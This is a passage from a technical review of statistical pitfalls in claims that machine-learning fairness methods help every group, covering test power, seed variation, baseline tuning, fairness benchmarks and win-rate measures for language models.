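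When a prediction is simply right or wrong, B can be −1, 0 or 1. The proof uses the noisiest case, in which B is never 0, and obtains R = 1 + ε². With this value of R, lowering the floor to 25% takes about 16,000 people per group for a gain of 1 percentage point and four equal groups. Cornelis and colleagues calculate that for a classifier with 17 yes-or-no attributes, the floor would stay above 25% even if the test data included everyone on Earth.

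The same arithmetic applies to non-inferiority, because telling a loss of Δ from no change is as hard as telling no change from a gain of Δ. With four groups and a 5-point margin, the floor falls to 25% at about 640 people per group. A test may need more people than that, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that any test achieves the floor.

### Datasets that were too small

Cornelis and colleagues applied the theorem to MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records. They trained neural networks with and without age and race to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days, and set ε at 0.2 percentage points. Adding the attributes lowered the error rate by 0.6 points for white patients over 45 and 0.4 for younger white patients, but raised it by 0.3 points for non-white patients over 45 and 2.2 for younger non-white patients. Although the test set had 13,337 patients, the floor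 on a hypothesis test's error was above 40% (the formula gives about 49%), so no test could reliably detect a benefit of 0.2 points. Relaxing the noisiest-case assumption would lower the floor only slightly, to about 45% if the two networks differed in whether they were right for only 10% of patients.

The apparent harm to younger non-white patients may still be real. The loss of 2.2 points is 11 times ε, and larger effects are easier to detect. But it amounts to a net 15 extra errors among 696 patients, and Cornelis and colleagues give no standard error for it.

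The results were better when the networks predicted the length of the stay in days. All four groups gained, and the floor was below 5%, so the theorem did not rule out testing. Cornelis and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis because the smallest estimated gain, 0.0021 in standardized squared error, exceeded their threshold of 0.002. This is weaker support than it appears because their rule ignores the estimate's standard error, and a low floor doesn't show that the rule is reliable.

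Sufficiency, one measure of the quality of the model's explanations, is based on how much a prediction changes when the model sees only its most important inputs. The smallest gain on this measure was 0.19, the largest apparent benefit in the regression experiment, but the floor was again above 40% because individual results varied so much.

The clearest cautionary example is the UCI Heart dataset, on which the models predicted whether a patient had heart disease. Adding age and sex raised accuracy by 5.9 points for men over 45 and 10 points for younger men, and left it unchanged for both groups of women. In the sample, this is a Pareto improvement. But the reported rates fit a test set of 91 people, seven of them younger women, with a net gain of four correct predictions. None of the tests on this dataset was reliable at ε = 0.002. Cornelis and colleagues calculate that the floor stays above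 25% for any gain smaller than about 12 points. That threshold seems too low, because it matches a version of the formula with 4ε² in place of ε², and the version they prove gives about 23 points.

### Variation that more test data can't remove

The calculations so far treat the two models as fixed. That is enough to compare two particular models, but a claim about a training method must also account for differences between training runs of the same model. A number called the seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

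Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured this variation in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of audio, changing only the random seed, and compared its word error rates for speakers of different ethnicities. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the highest and lowest error rates across the six runs differed by 4.68 percentage points. That range was 2.7 times as wide as the usual 95% interval for a single run, which was 1.76 points. The interval came from bootstrapping, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the test recordings, so it reflects variation due to the choice of recordings but not variation due to training.

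The ratio of 2.7 probably understates the problem, because six draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.5 standard deviations, while a 95% interval spans 3.9. Adjusting for this gives a standard deviation between runs of roughly 1.8 points, about four times the sampling error, although six runs are too few to estimate it precisely. With that much variation, showing that a new training method lowers this group's score by no more than 2 points would take at least ten runs of each method.

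A bigger test set wouldn't have helped much. On another dataset, Ginjala and colleagues increased the number of recordings labeled by accent from 2,333 to 8,998. The bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed (1.27 to 1.22). Ordinary accuracy checks also didn't reveal how much the runs differed. The six runs' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but differed by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection.

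How much the seed matters depends on the group and the training data. Ginjala and colleagues varied both the seed and how strongly the model compressed the audio. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, but only 5% for age groups and 9% for gender. With 960 hours of more varied training audio, the seed had a much weaker effect on most measures. Researchers therefore can't simply copy the number of runs they need from another study.

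Less obvious technical choices seem to matter less. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the trained models and test records fixed and varied the computer's arithmetic. Changing only how the computer rounded and added numbers altered some individual decisions but none of the audits' verdicts in the main, unweighted analysis. The compressed formats that companies often use to run models more cheaply had larger effects. Across three of the models, these formats changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts for which the sampling interval already included the pass mark, and none of the other 43. A result well clear of the pass mark is therefore unlikely to depend on the hardware.

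### When the verdict depends on the margin

A model can also change after researchers test it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated an audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after a year, using the same model name and identical prompts. The model decided how much to invest in a startup whose founder's name and university varied. Facchini estimated nine effects, such as the advantage of having a French name instead of a white American one, and tested whether each had stayed the same.

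A claim that no group lost needs only a non-inferiority test, which rules out a fall as large as the margin. Showing that something has stayed the same takes an equivalence test, which adds a second test to rule out a rise that large. Both tests must pass to show equivalence, so by the intersection-union principle each can use the full 5% level.

Facchini measured the effects in standard deviations of the amount invested. With a margin of 0.20, five of the nine effects passed, including those for female founders and for founders with Latinx or Roma names. The four that failed were the effects of French, Han Chinese and Kurdish names and of attending a Chinese university. With a margin of 0.10, none passed. Facchini hadn't specified these tests in advance, so neither margin is clearly the right one.

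The result for Kurdish names shows why a third verdict is necessary. Their advantage over white American names fell from 0.16 to 0.05. This change was not significant, but the equivalence test couldn't rule out a change of 0.20, so the data don't settle whether the effect changed. The model gave 5,400 answers in each round, but the study had only six Kurdish names, and asking about the same name again adds little information about how the model treats Kurdish names in general.

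Failing an equivalence test is not evidence of a difference, and with little data the test can be impossible to pass. Arboretti and colleagues warn that the standard procedure may have almost no chance of finding a drug equivalent to itself. The 50-prompt example is an extreme case, with a standard error of 10 points and a margin of 5. Ruling out a fall of more than 5 points would take a measured gain of more than 11 points, and ruling out a rise of more than 5 would take a measured loss of more than 11. The test requires ruling out both, which no single result could do.

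### Choosing the best run

Variation between runs is also a problem when researchers choose which run to report. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the best of six runs will on average score about 2.3 points above the typical run, even if the method does nothing. Comparing the best run of a new method with a single run of the baseline could therefore show a gain for the worst-served group that is due only to luck.

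*A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, by Li and Brunskill (2026), shows that results can also depend on how researchers randomly split their data. Li and Brunskill asked whether choosing a treatment for each person works better on average than giving everyone the single best treatment. A simple approach is to choose the treatments using a random half of the data and evaluate them on the other half. They tried this with 100 random splits of data from 647 patients with depression, for whom earlier studies had found no benefit from personalizing. The method found a significant benefit in 8% of the splits. In job-training data to which they had added a real benefit, it found no significant benefit in 11% of the splits.

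If 8% of random splits of the depression data give a significant benefit, a researcher who tried 12 splits would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that did. Li and Brunskill's own test averages over many splits, so it depends much less on any one of them. It detected the benefit in the job-training data but found no significant benefit in the depression data. But it tests the average benefit over everyone, so some groups could lose even if the result is positive.

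The intersection-union principle accounts for testing one model on many groups, but it doesn't protect against selecting from many models. Suppose ten candidates each harm some group by as much as the margin, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If their results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. To avoid this, researchers can choose the model on one set of data and run the final tests on another, or correct for the number of candidates. If the claim is about the method, they should also report results for every seed and give the baseline the same number of attempts.

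### Harm to individuals

A group can pass all these tests while some of its members lose, because every test concerns the group's average. Individual losses can't be observed directly, since each person in a randomized experiment receives either the old treatment or the new one, and nobody can see how that person would have fared under the other. Caughey and colleagues describe a way to test for such losses in these experiments.

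For this test, researchers assume that the new treatment affected nobody. Each person's outcome would then have been the same under either treatment, so researchers can reshuffle the treatment labels and recompute the difference in outcomes between the two treatments. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. The p-value is the share of reshuffles in which the new treatment looks at least as harmful as it did in the real experiment.

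Statisticians have often criticized this procedure because hardly anyone believes that a treatment affects nobody. Caughey and colleagues prove that it also works for a more realistic null hypothesis, that the treatment harmed nobody but may have helped some people. If the treatment helped some people, a result that looks harmful is even less likely than if it had no effect. A small p-value is therefore evidence against every case in which all the effects are zero or positive.

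They illustrate the opposite test, for benefit, with 16 people, half of whom received the treatment. The treated half scored 1.13 higher on average, and the p-value was 0.040 under the assumption that the treatment affected nobody. The p-value fell to 0.027 when they assumed that the treatment had harmed two of the people, and to 0.002 when they assumed that it had lowered everyone's score by 1. The assumption of no effect gives the largest p-value, so rejecting it also rejects the others.

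The proof requires a measure that never falls when a treated person's outcome rises or an untreated person's outcome falls. The difference in averages qualifies, but Student's t statistic doesn't. Caughey and colleagues recommend Stephenson rank statistics for finding large effects on a few people. These can show that a treatment helped someone even when it was harmful on average and, by the same logic, that it harmed someone even when the average rose. Repeating the test for different sizes of effect also gives a confidence limit for the largest harm to any individual.

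Researchers comparing two classifiers often don't need a randomized experiment, because they can run both on the same person's record and see whether a right answer became a wrong one. Randomization matters when they can observe only one outcome per person, such as how much a student learned from a tutoring system. A significant result then shows that the treatment harmed at least one person, so it wasn't a Pareto improvement in the strict sense. A non-significant result can't show that it was one, because harm to one person in a large experiment would barely change any of these statistics.

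## How the choice of baseline creates or removes a gain

A new model can look better for every group just because the baseline was worse than it needed to be. Suppose ordinary training (ERM) with default settings is 78% accurate for one group and 58% for another, and a new fairness method reaches 80% and 60%. The new method is a Pareto improvement over that baseline. But if a little tuning would have raised ERM to 81% and 61%, the new method is one point less accurate for both groups than tuned ERM.

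A baseline can create an apparent gain in ways other than being untuned. The new method may use a stronger underlying model, which would have produced the gain without any fairness technique. The baseline may have been trained on less suitable data, as the single-reward models in MaxMin-RLHF's headline comparison probably were. Or researchers may compare the two under different constraints, for example by requiring the baseline to equalize the groups' error rates exactly while the new method only has to bring them close.

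Researchers have had no settled practice for choosing a baseline. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on bias mitigation. They quote an earlier survey's open questions, which include "which mechanisms should be used for comparison?"

### Tuning only the new method

Before training a model, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Good values differ between datasets, so researchers usually try many.

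In *FairPrep* (2019), Schelter, He and colleagues inspected the code that Friedler and colleagues had used to compare fairness methods. The code tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings. It also chose the fairness methods' settings by their performance on the test data, which researchers are supposed to reserve for the final evaluation. Both mistakes can make a fairness method look better than it is.

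Schelter and colleagues tested how much tuning matters by training logistic regressions and decision trees to predict credit risk for the 1,000 people in the German Credit dataset. They combined each classifier with five fairness methods, with and without tuning, and repeated everything with 16 random seeds, for 1,344 runs. Tuning the underlying classifier often raised accuracy and also made the fairness measures vary less between runs. They suspect that untuned classifiers explain why Friedler and colleagues' results depended so much on how the data were split, although they couldn't reproduce those results directly.

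A more basic mistake can ruin a baseline. When Schelter and colleagues trained logistic regression on 118 firefighters' promotion results without the routine step of putting all numerical inputs on the same scale, its accuracy often fell below 50%, and almost any working model would be a Pareto improvement over a baseline that weak.

### What happens when ERM gets a fair chance

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared ERM with ten other methods on ten collections of medical images, ranging from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. They trained more than 7,000 models and applied the same selection rule to every method. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. No method was significantly better than ERM on overall AUC, on the AUC of the worst-off group or on the gap between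 groups. This was true for new images from the same source and for images from elsewhere.

The test they used needs large differences, however. For each dataset and each way of dividing patients, they ranked the methods from best to worst, and then averaged each method's ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, a Nemenyi test treats two methods as different only if their average ranks are further apart than

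CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of rankings, and q is a constant that depends on k. For 11 methods, q is 3.22 at the 5% level. The datasets offer 20 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, so if all 20 entered the test, two methods would have to be about 3.4 places apart. One method, SWAD, had the best average rank for both overall and worst-group AUC, and the test can't exclude the possibility that it is really better than ERM. SWAD averages a model's weights over many points in training and makes no use of groups.

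Zong and colleagues also showed that researchers can produce a gain for the worst-off group without any fairness method. They took the same set of ERM models and compared three rules for choosing among them. One rule picked the model with the best overall AUC. Another considered only models on the Pareto frontier and picked the one with the best AUC for the worst-off group. For worst-group AUC, the Pareto rule had an average rank of about 1.5 and the overall-AUC rule about 2.5, a significant difference. The Pareto rule's loss in overall AUC wasn't significant. So if researchers choose their new method's model by its worst-group score and the baseline's model by its overall score, they should expect a gain for the worst-off group even if the method does nothing.

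### A benchmark built around a strong baseline

The NH-Fair benchmark, by Tan and colleagues, tries to give ERM the best chance it can. It covers seven image datasets and 13 other methods. Some of the methods change the training data:

- RandAugment applies random rotations, shifts and similar changes to the images. Tan and colleagues left out color changes, which could have altered skin tones.
- Mixup blends pairs of images from different groups.
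- Resampling, Bias Mimicking and FIS change which examples the model learns from, or how often.

The other methods change the model or how it learns. GapReg and MCDP penalize differences between groups, LAFTR and FSCL try to make the model's internal features less dependent on group membership, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the group with the highest error. The other methods also include separate classifiers for each group, DFR (which retrains only a model's last layer), and OxonFair (a post-processing toolkit).

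Tan and colleagues tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. To choose the baseline, they scored every ERM model on both groups and took the best score any model reached for each group. These two scores define a "utopia point", which usually no single model reaches. The baseline is the model closest to it. Suppose three ERM models score (90, 80), (86, 85) and (88, 84) on the two groups. The utopia point is then (90, 85). The first model is 5 points away, the second is 4, and the third is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, so the third becomes the baseline.

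They then sorted the other methods' models into four zones by comparing both groups' scores with the baseline's:

| Zone | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | gains | gains |
| Sub-optimal | loses | gains |
| Degradation | loses | loses |
| Unwanted | gains | loses |

For each method, they looked for a model in the optimal zone, where every model is a Pareto improvement over the baseline. If there were several, they took the one with the smallest gap between groups. If there were none, they tried the sub-optimal zone and then the degradation zone. They never chose a model from the unwanted zone.

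Most fairness methods did not significantly outperform ERM. The ranking test was even less sensitive here than in MEDFAIR, because it compared 13 methods, including ERM, on only seven datasets. By the formula above, two methods' average ranks had to differ by about 6.9 for the difference to be significant. Even a method that came first on every dataset would have significantly outperformed ERM only if ERM's average rank was about eighth or worse.

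### The gain from data augmentation

RandAugment was the most consistent of the 13 methods. Tan and colleagues conclude that it often improves fairness and accuracy together, although nobody designed it to reduce bias. The table gives test scores for ERM and then RandAugment, averaged over five runs. The scores are AUC (as a percentage) for the two skin datasets and accuracy for the others. The better-off group's score is the worse-off group's score plus the reported gap.

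| Dataset | Task | Groups | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | wavy hair | gender | 83.76 → 83.89 | 90.52 → 90.69 |
| UTKFace | gender | white or not | 91.78 → 92.19 | 94.04 → 94.53 |
| FairFace | race | gender | 66.34 → 67.69 | 67.21 → 69.13 |
| Facet | visible face | gender | 64.25 → 64.94 | 68.56 → 68.72 |
| HAM10000 | malignant lesion | age | 84.67 → 84.67 | 88.78 → 89.66 |
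| Fitzpatrick17k | malignant lesion | skin type | 88.39 → 90.15 | 91.31 → 92.66 |
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 84.20 → 84.52 | 87.07 → 87.66 |

Taken at face value, this is a Pareto improvement on all seven datasets, although the worse-off group on HAM10000 neither gains nor loses. It is less clearly a success at making groups more equal, because the gap between them widened on five of the seven.

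Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Based on the reported standard deviations, the worse-off group's gain is about six standard errors on FairFace and nearly three on Fitzpatrick17k, but less than 1.5 on each of the other datasets. On HAM10000 the standard error is about 1.7 points, so RandAugment could have lowered the worse-off group's performance by 2 points undetected.

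The agreement between datasets is better evidence. Overall scores rose on all seven, which would happen by chance once in 128 times if RandAugment made no difference. But with 13 methods to choose from, the chance that at least one would raise scores on all seven by chance alone would be roughly 10%.

Even this carefully chosen baseline wasn't as strong as it could have been. The main search covered two optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training) and a single batch size, the number of images the model sees per training step. In separate experiments, Tan and colleagues trained ERM with other optimizers and batch sizes. On four of the seven datasets, at least one of these ERM models beat RandAugment's reported results, both overall and for the worse-off group:

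| Dataset | Change to ERM | ERM, worse-off group | RandAugment, worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | batch size 64 | 92.53 | 92.19 |
| HAM10000 | batch size 64 | 86.08 | 84.67 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | AdamW optimizer | 90.45 | 90.15 |
| Waterbirds | Adagrad optimizer | 87.10 | 84.52 |

This comparison favors ERM because RandAugment didn't get the same extra options and ERM's best results were selected after the fact. But it shows that a baseline can easily move by as much as the gain researchers are trying to measure. On HAM10000, reducing the batch size from 256 to 64 raised ERM's average score for both groups by more than a point.

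The choice of dataset can also make gains look easier to achieve than they are. The groups in Waterbirds are photographs of birds against land or water, not people. DFR raised the worse-off group's accuracy by 4.9 points on Waterbirds but lowered it by 3.9 points on FairFace. Tan and colleagues warn that methods that correct for a misleading background may do much less to reduce differences between groups of people.

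### Does choosing by zone favor harmless gains?

Searching for a model in the optimal zone could itself produce apparent gains that harm neither group. Suppose a fairness method has no effect, so its 100 candidate models are equivalent to 100 more ERM models. If the two groups' scores rise and fall together, the best candidate has a 50% chance of beating the best of the original 100 ERM models and landing in the optimal zone. With 200 candidates, the chance is 67%. Both chances are lower if the groups' scores vary separately, because a candidate must then score high by chance for both groups.

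Tan and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the baseline as the best result of its own search, instead of comparing the best of many candidates with a single ERM run.

The researchers chose each model using validation data, which is separate from the training and test data. They then used the test data to check which zone each chosen model was actually in. For eight of the methods, the table gives the number of datasets, out of seven, on which the chosen model was in the optimal zone.

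| Method | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 7 |
| DFR | 7 | 2 |
| FSCL | 6 | 4 |
| Mixup | 4 | 3 |
| MCDP | 4 | 2 |
| Resampling | 3 | 2 |
| FIS | 2 | 0 |
| GroupDRO | 2 | 1 |

The total falls from 35 of 56 to 21 of 56. Without RandAugment, it falls by half, from 28 to 14. Judged by its zones on the validation data, DFR would have seemed harmless on every dataset, but on the test data it left at least one group worse off on five of the seven. This may be because DFR retrains the model's last layer on a small balanced dataset, which the original version of the method takes from the validation data. If Tan and colleagues did the same, they chose models partly by how well the models fit data already used to train them.

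On the test data, the 12 methods other than RandAugment were in the optimal zone in 22 of 83 cases, or 27%. (OxonFair can't handle the seven categories in FairFace, so it has only six results.) A method exactly as good as ERM would land there by chance 25% of the time if the groups' scores varied independently, and more often if they tended to move together. So these counts are no evidence that the 12 methods as a whole produce Pareto improvements over a well-tuned baseline.

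Choosing by zone can also hide gains. The rule takes the model with the smallest gap within the optimal zone, and that model may be far from the best for either group. When Tan and colleagues instead chose GroupDRO's model for HAM10000 by overall score, it reached 85.23 for the worse-off group and 89.56 for the better-off one, against 84.67 and 88.78 for ERM. The model chosen by zone scored 83.98 and 88.96. GroupDRO was therefore a Pareto improvement over ERM on the test data only when its model was chosen by overall score, though the runs varied too much for either result to be reliable.

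The rule for choosing the baseline can also create an apparent gain. If Tan and colleagues had picked the ERM model with the best overall score on HAM10000, the worse-off group's baseline would have been 83.61 instead of 84.67. RandAugment would then have appeared to help that group by about a point, but it made no difference against the baseline they used.

### Comparing models at the same level of disparity

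A better underlying model can help both groups more than any fairness method does. On UTKFace, Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, scored 96.89% for the worse-off group without any training on the dataset. ERM scored 91.78%, and the best of the 13 methods scored 92.62%. On CelebA, Gemma 3 was far worse than ERM. If researchers add a fairness method and change the underlying model at the same time, they can't tell which change helped.

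*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) presents a way to separate real gains from those created by the choice of baseline, for classifiers that give each person a score, such as the probability of repaying a loan. The method builds on post-processing, which leaves the scores unchanged and adjusts each group's threshold for a positive decision. Post-processing is simple, and many researchers had assumed that more complicated methods could outperform it.

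Cruz and Hardt measured a classifier's disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate (the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies) or the false positive rate (the share of people with a negative outcome whom it flags as positive). A classifier with zero disparity satisfies equalized odds, which requires both rates to be the same across groups.

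Post-processing usually aims for a disparity of exactly zero, while its competitors usually allow some. With invented numbers, a typical comparison might look like this:

| Model | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary training | 82.0% | 0.20 |
| A, post-processed to exact equality | 78.5% | 0 |
| B, a new fairness method | 80.0% | 0.05 |

Model B is 1.5 points more accurate than the post-processed model, but its constraint is looser. Nor can we compare B directly with the original A, which is more accurate but has four times the disparity. Unprocessing resolves this in three steps:

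1. Remove B's constraint. Keep its scores, but choose whichever threshold gives each group the highest accuracy, ignoring disparity. Suppose B's accuracy rises to 81.0% and its disparity to 0.16.
2. Compare the two unconstrained models. A is more accurate, at 82.0% against 81.0%, so its scores are more useful for this purpose.
3. Post-process A to the disparity that B had originally, 0.05. Suppose this gives an accuracy of 80.6%.

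A now exceeds B's 80.0% accuracy at the same disparity. B's apparent advantage came from its looser constraint. If B had been more accurate in step 2, its training would have produced better scores, and post-processing B would have been the right choice.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios based on six datasets. Five datasets came from US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and tasks such as predicting income or employment. The sixth covered medical expenses. In each scenario, they trained 50 models with each of 20 algorithms, including ordinary classifiers and classifiers combined with fairness methods. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, picked the most accurate, and post-processed it to a range of disparities. On the test data, this model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, to within the 95% confidence intervals.

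Finding no difference is stronger evidence when samples are large, as they were here. Each census dataset had at least about 120,000 test records, so the sampling error in accuracy was about a tenth of a percentage point.

On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from an algorithm that included a fairness method. Such a method may produce better scores for post-processing to use. Some of the methods also take much more computing than ordinary training (one took about ten times as long), which may give them an advantage unrelated to fairness.

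Theory gives a reason to expect the main result. Hardt and two colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions from the available information, post-processing them is close to the best way to equalize error rates. Standard methods probably produce scores this good on tabular data, such as census records. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, so their result may not hold for those kinds of data.

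### Why the best trade-off may help no group

Cruz and Hardt's frontier is between overall accuracy and disparity, not over groups. If we measure a group's outcome by accuracy, post-processing the unprocessed model cannot be a Pareto improvement over it. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, and each group has its own threshold, so the thresholds that maximize overall accuracy also maximize each group's accuracy given the scores, at least on the data used to set them. Moving a threshold to reduce disparity can only lower that group's accuracy or leave it unchanged. Reducing disparity this way is a form of levelling down, although a group could still gain on another measure, such as the share of its creditworthy members who get a loan.

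Many classifiers apply a single threshold to everyone. Step 1 of unprocessing instead gives each group its own most accurate threshold, which can produce a Pareto improvement. On the data used to choose the thresholds, this change can't reduce any group's accuracy and may raise some. A complicated method's gain over a single-threshold baseline could therefore come from using group membership, which separate thresholds would have exploited just as well. To rule this out, researchers can tune the baseline's thresholds for each group on validation data, then compare every group's accuracy on fresh test data.

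### Post-processing in eight settings

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports less favorable results for post-processing. Narla applied a standard tool from the open-source library Fairlearn in eight settings, including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two of the settings use the same law-school data, so there are seven independent sources. Narla mainly measured demographic parity difference, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions.

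Among the 14 combinations of model and setting in which this gap was initially above 0.2, post-processing reduced it in nine. Among the four in which the gap was initially below 0.05, it made the gap larger in three. But Narla's own checks show that much of the apparent harm came from how the study measured and applied the method:

- **Very small groups.** The criminal-justice test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A single prediction could move a group's rate from 0 to 100%, and the measure always uses the two most extreme groups. When Narla kept only groups with at least 30 test records, 13 of the 14 large gaps shrank.
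- **Thresholds fitted to training data.** A random forest can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so thresholds that work on those examples may fail on new ones. On students' math results, post-processing a random forest increased the gap from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the gap fell to 0.007.
- **A different goal.** The original models used default thresholds, while the post-processed ones aimed for the highest balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative cases. This change alone can greatly alter a model's decisions.

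One consumer-loan model originally predicted that under 4% of borrowers would default, and it flagged the lowest-income quarter 2.8 times as often as the highest-income quarter. After post-processing, it flagged about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the true default rate. Narla acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of the fairness constraint from the effect of the new goal, maximizing balanced accuracy, because it didn't include an unconstrained baseline with the same goal. Unprocessing with that goal would provide the missing baseline.

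The results for small gaps are also hard to interpret. A gap can't be negative, so one that starts at 0.005 can rise much more than it can fall. In agricultural lending, post-processing increased one model's gap from 0.009 to 0.031, while its predicted default rate rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. In relative terms, the rates for two of the main types of business moved closer together. One was flagged 0.65 times as often as the other before post-processing and 1.04 times as often afterward.

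None of this contradicts Cruz and Hardt, who chose thresholds on validation data, used only the largest racial groups and compared models at equal disparity. Narla's results show how the same technique can appear to fail without those precautions. Narla reports disparities and overall accuracy but not accuracy for each group, so the results don't show whether accuracy fell for any group.

### Changing predictions at random

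Fairea, a benchmarking method that Hort and three colleagues published in 2021, provides an even simpler baseline that requires no fairness method. It replaces a random share of a model's predictions with a single fixed answer. This usually makes the model less accurate, but it also reduces disparity because everyone whose prediction is replaced gets the same answer. Increasing the share step by step traces a line from the original model to one that gives everyone that answer.

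Suppose a model is 80% accurate and gives positive predictions to one group 20 percentage points more often than to another. Suppose also that 60% of people have a negative outcome, so that always predicting "no" is right 60% of the time. On average, replacing the predictions for a random share f of people with "no" gives

accuracy = 80 − 20f

gap = 20 × (1 − f)

| Share replaced | Accuracy | Gap |
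|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20 points |
| 25% | 75% | 15 points |
| 40% | 72% | 12 points |
| 100% | 60% | 0 points |

A fairness method that reduced the gap to 12 points with 71% accuracy would be worse than overwriting 40% of the predictions at random. Its designers could truthfully report that it cut the gap by 40%, and a reader who hadn't seen the results of random overwriting might think the loss of accuracy was reasonable.

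Beating the line is a low standard, though, and a method can do it even if some group loses accuracy. A method with a 12-point gap and 77% accuracy would be far above the line, but overall accuracy would have fallen from 80%, so at least one group must have lost accuracy.

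## What a win rate measures and what it misses

Researchers usually compare language models by win rate. Even with a fair baseline, a win rate measures only how often the new model beats it. How well the model serves a group also depends on how large the wins and losses are, and on outcomes the judge wasn't asked to assess.

### How the opponent sets the scale

RLHF's formula for choices between two answers, called the Bradley-Terry model, also describes how a win rate behaves. If a model's answers are worth r to a group and the opponent's are worth r_opponent, then

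win rate = σ(r − r_opponent).

This curve is steep near 50% and flat near 0% and 100%. The table shows how far the win rate falls when a model's reward drops by one unit.

| Opponent, compared with the original model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units stronger | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Equal | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 2 units weaker | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 3 units weaker | 95% | 88% | 7 points |

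Researchers normally use one opponent for every group, but the baseline's win rate against that opponent differs between groups. Suppose the baseline wins 95% of the time for the majority and 50% of the time for the minority. A new model lowers the majority's reward by half a unit and raises the minority's by the same amount. The minority's win rate rises by 12 points, while the majority's falls by only 3. With 200 prompts per model, the majority's fall is about 1.2 standard errors, so the researchers could report a large gain for the minority and no significant loss for either group. If the majority had also started at 50%, the same loss of reward would have lowered its win rate by 12 points, or 2.5 standard errors.

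A non-inferiority margin in percentage points has the same weakness. A 5-point margin allows a loss of 0.20 units for a group that starts at 50%, but 0.75 units for one that starts at 95%. Researchers can avoid this by setting the margin in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals the difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model. But they then need about 5.3 times as many prompts to detect the same small loss at 95% as at 50%.

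This problem probably didn't distort the MaxMin-RLHF results, since all the win rates were between 44% and 60%. It is a bigger concern for SharedRep-RLHF, whose opponent was so strong that one group's win rate started below 5%.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of opponent matters. They had five LLM judges compare every pair of 22 language models on 750 prompts, then checked how well comparisons with a single opponent reproduced the full ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.96 for the best opponent and 0.82 for the worst, where 1 is perfect agreement. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so any of them could have become much worse on those prompts without changing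 its win rate.

They recommend an opponent of middling strength for leaderboards and a direct contest for comparing a new method with an existing one. For a claimed Pareto improvement, the new model would therefore compete against the baseline separately for each group. The break-even point is then 50%, where the win-rate curve is steepest.

### Small wins and large losses

A direct contest still counts every win equally. Take a new model whose answers are slightly better for a group on 60% of prompts (+1 each) and much worse on the other 40% (−3 each). Its win rate is 60%, but the average change in benefit is

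0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6.

A model that wins 60% of the time makes the group better off on average only if its losses are less than 1.5 times as large as its wins. The win rate doesn't measure how large the wins and losses are.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a more extreme example. One model wins two prompts out of three with improvements worth 0.2 each, and the other wins the third by correcting a dangerous medical error, worth 100. They prove that no training algorithm can always find the model its developer would like best using only ordinal data, which record which answer someone preferred but not by how much. Two people can agree about every pair of answers and still prefer different models, because they disagree about which prompts matter most. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss when users have different tastes as the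 best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that the trained model delivers.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, but consistency is a poor guide to importance. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everybody would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and almost everybody would prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. The model would score these as equally large improvements. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of answers, which is too few to estimate how consistently people choose. The same objection applies to the units of reward in the previous table, because they measure how predictable a group's choices are, not how much the group benefits.

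Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these amounts from five people. Giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than making a simple choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The amounts therefore contain information that the choices don't, although the payments were hypothetical and the test favored the model trained on the same type of data.

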